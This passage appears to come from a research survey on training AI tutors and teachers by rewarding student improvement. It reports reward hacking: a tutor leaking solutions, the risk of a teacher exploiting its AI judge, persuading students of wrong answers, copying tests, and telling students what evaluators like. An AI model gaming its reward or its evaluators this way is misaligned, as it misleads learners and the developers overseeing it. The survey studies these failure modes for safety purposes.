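$$\Delta=\frac{p_{\text{post}}-p_{\text{pre}}}{1-p_{\text{pre}}}$$

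A student that improves from 40% to 70% has made half of the possible gain, so $\Delta$ is 0.5.

The tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. Doing so no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it. The researchers therefore had an AI judge check whether the tutor made a false statement or gave away the solution. If the tutor did either, it received a fixed penalty however much the student improved.

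Under these conditions, a reward model rated a four-billion-parameter tutor's replies above a human teacher's 78% of the time, up from 30% before training. For a 27-billion-parameter tutor, the rate rose from 82% to 89%. These figures reflect the reward model's ratings, not how much a person would learn from the replies. The student model's weights did not change during the tutor's training, so "learning" meant only that the student's own notes helped it with the next problem.

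The larger tutor also learned to ask students more than twice as often to justify their reasoning, although this wasn't part of the reward. But it no longer reduced its help over time, because doing so pays off in later lessons and the reward covered only one conversation.

*Sherpa* (2026) also rewards a teacher for the student's improvement over its unaided score. It tests the student on the original problem with the conversation still available, so leaking the answer would increase the teacher's reward unless something else in the training prevents it.

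Persuasion is harder to rule out than leaking. Sakana's reward measures how probable the student finds the solution the researchers supplied. If that solution were wrong, a convincing argument for it would earn the same reward. This risk is small in mathematics, where developers can check the solutions, but much larger for questions without an agreed answer. Saha and colleagues showed how much a teacher can harm a student that trusts it. When they had the teacher explain the questions where it expected to help least, the student's accuracy fell to the level of guessing once the teacher had explained 60% of questions. Macina and colleagues' check for false statements offers some protection, but only as long as the teacher doesn't learn to exploit the judge.

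### Training a teacher for the student's conduct

None of these studies rewarded a teacher for its student's conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* came closer by changing the teacher's instructions and measuring how the students then behaved. But people chose the instructions, and the teacher didn't learn from the results.

A developer could automate that process by rewarding the teacher according to how a student behaves after training on its examples. Each reward would require training a student, which would take a lot of compute. Sakana's shortcut of placing the explanation in the student's context would take less, but it would measure only how the student behaves while the explanation is there.

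The reward could also go wrong in the same way as a tutor's. A teacher rewarded on a fixed set of tests could learn to write near-copies of them. That kind of training left Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaving in less familiar situations. The teacher might also learn to tell the student what the evaluators like. The student's answer about blood-pressure tablets could improve whether the teacher explained why a double dose is dangerous or hinted that evaluators reward warnings. Only the explanation would help the student with a danger the evaluators hadn't thought of, so the developer would need to test the student on dangers that weren't used to set the teacher's reward.
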